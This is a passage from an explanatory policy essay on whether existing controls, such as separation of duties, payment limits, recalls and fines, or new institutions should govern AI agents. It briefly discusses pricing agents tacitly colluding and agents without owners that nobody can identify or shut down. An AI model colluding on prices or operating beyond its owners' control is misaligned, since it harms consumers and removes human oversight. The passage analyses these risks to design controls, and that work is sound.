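Reid and colleagues find merit in two opposing views of how to address these gaps. The first is that organisations already know how to manage imperfect workers by limiting permissions, separating duties, keeping records and checking suppliers, and can extend these controls to agents. The advice from Australia's cyber security agency and its partners to manage agents within existing security frameworks reflects this view. The second is that agents break the assumptions behind those controls, because they act too fast for people to intervene, one design can run as thousands of identical copies, and neither dismissal nor a fine deters them.

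Separation of duties, the rule that whoever proposes a payment may not approve it, shows where the two views differ. The rule protects a company because the proposer cannot pay alone and the approver may notice a mistake. The limit on the proposer works as well with agents as with people, since software can enforce it, but the approver is less likely to notice a mistake if both agents run on the same model. The insurer should therefore keep the rule but give the approving agent the policy record, or have an ordinary program compare the dates.

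The speed of agents is a weaker reason to create new institutions when a failure stays inside one company than when it spreads between companies. The insurer can already set a payment limit in the bank's software, and that limit acts as fast as any agent. But when a failure spreads through five companies in a minute, somebody needs the authority to stop all five systems before their managers can meet.

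Because customers run copies of the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once, which would be very unusual in a workforce of people who think independently. But the developer may be able to correct every copy with one update. Manufacturers already recall faulty products, and a similar system could work for agents if the developer knew who was running them. It would work less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't force people to install the correction.

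Nobody can punish an agent, but this matters less when the law can punish its owner. A fine larger than the profit from collusion would give shops a reason to watch their pricing agents. But the agents' conduct may not be illegal, so a new body with the same legal powers would face the same problem. Punishing owners fails more completely when nobody can find them, or when harm comes from thousands of small decisions that were each reasonable.

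| Gap | What familiar controls can do | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Vague handoffs | Fixed forms, named owners and fault tests | Shared definitions between companies |
| Too much delegated authority | Narrow permissions, checked at each action | Identities that other companies accept |
| Shared errors | A check against independent records | Which companies rely on the same model |
| Tacit collusion | Marketplace monitoring, and fines where an agreement exists | A legal rule for prices that agents match without one |
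| Sudden mass reactions | Halts and delays within one market | Authority to halt several platforms together |
| Agents without an owner | Blocking them from one company's systems | Someone able to identify them and shut them down |

Extending familiar controls therefore works well for the gaps inside one company, which most companies already face. The case for new institutions is strongest for identifying agents, stopping them across platforms, and dealing with agents that have no owner. Even these proposals borrow from certificate issuers, stock exchanges and internet security teams. Much of the disagreement is about who would have the authority and money to run the new institutions.

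It is harder to decide when to close each gap. Reid and colleagues argue that shared infrastructure is cheaper to build now than after large populations of agents depend on something else. But building early could tie companies to a system designed for problems that never arise. A system for identifying agents is the easiest part to justify building now, because audits, refunds and reputation systems all need it whatever happens next. Standardising a way to detect dangerous abilities in groups of agents would be premature, because researchers haven't yet agreed on what it should measure.
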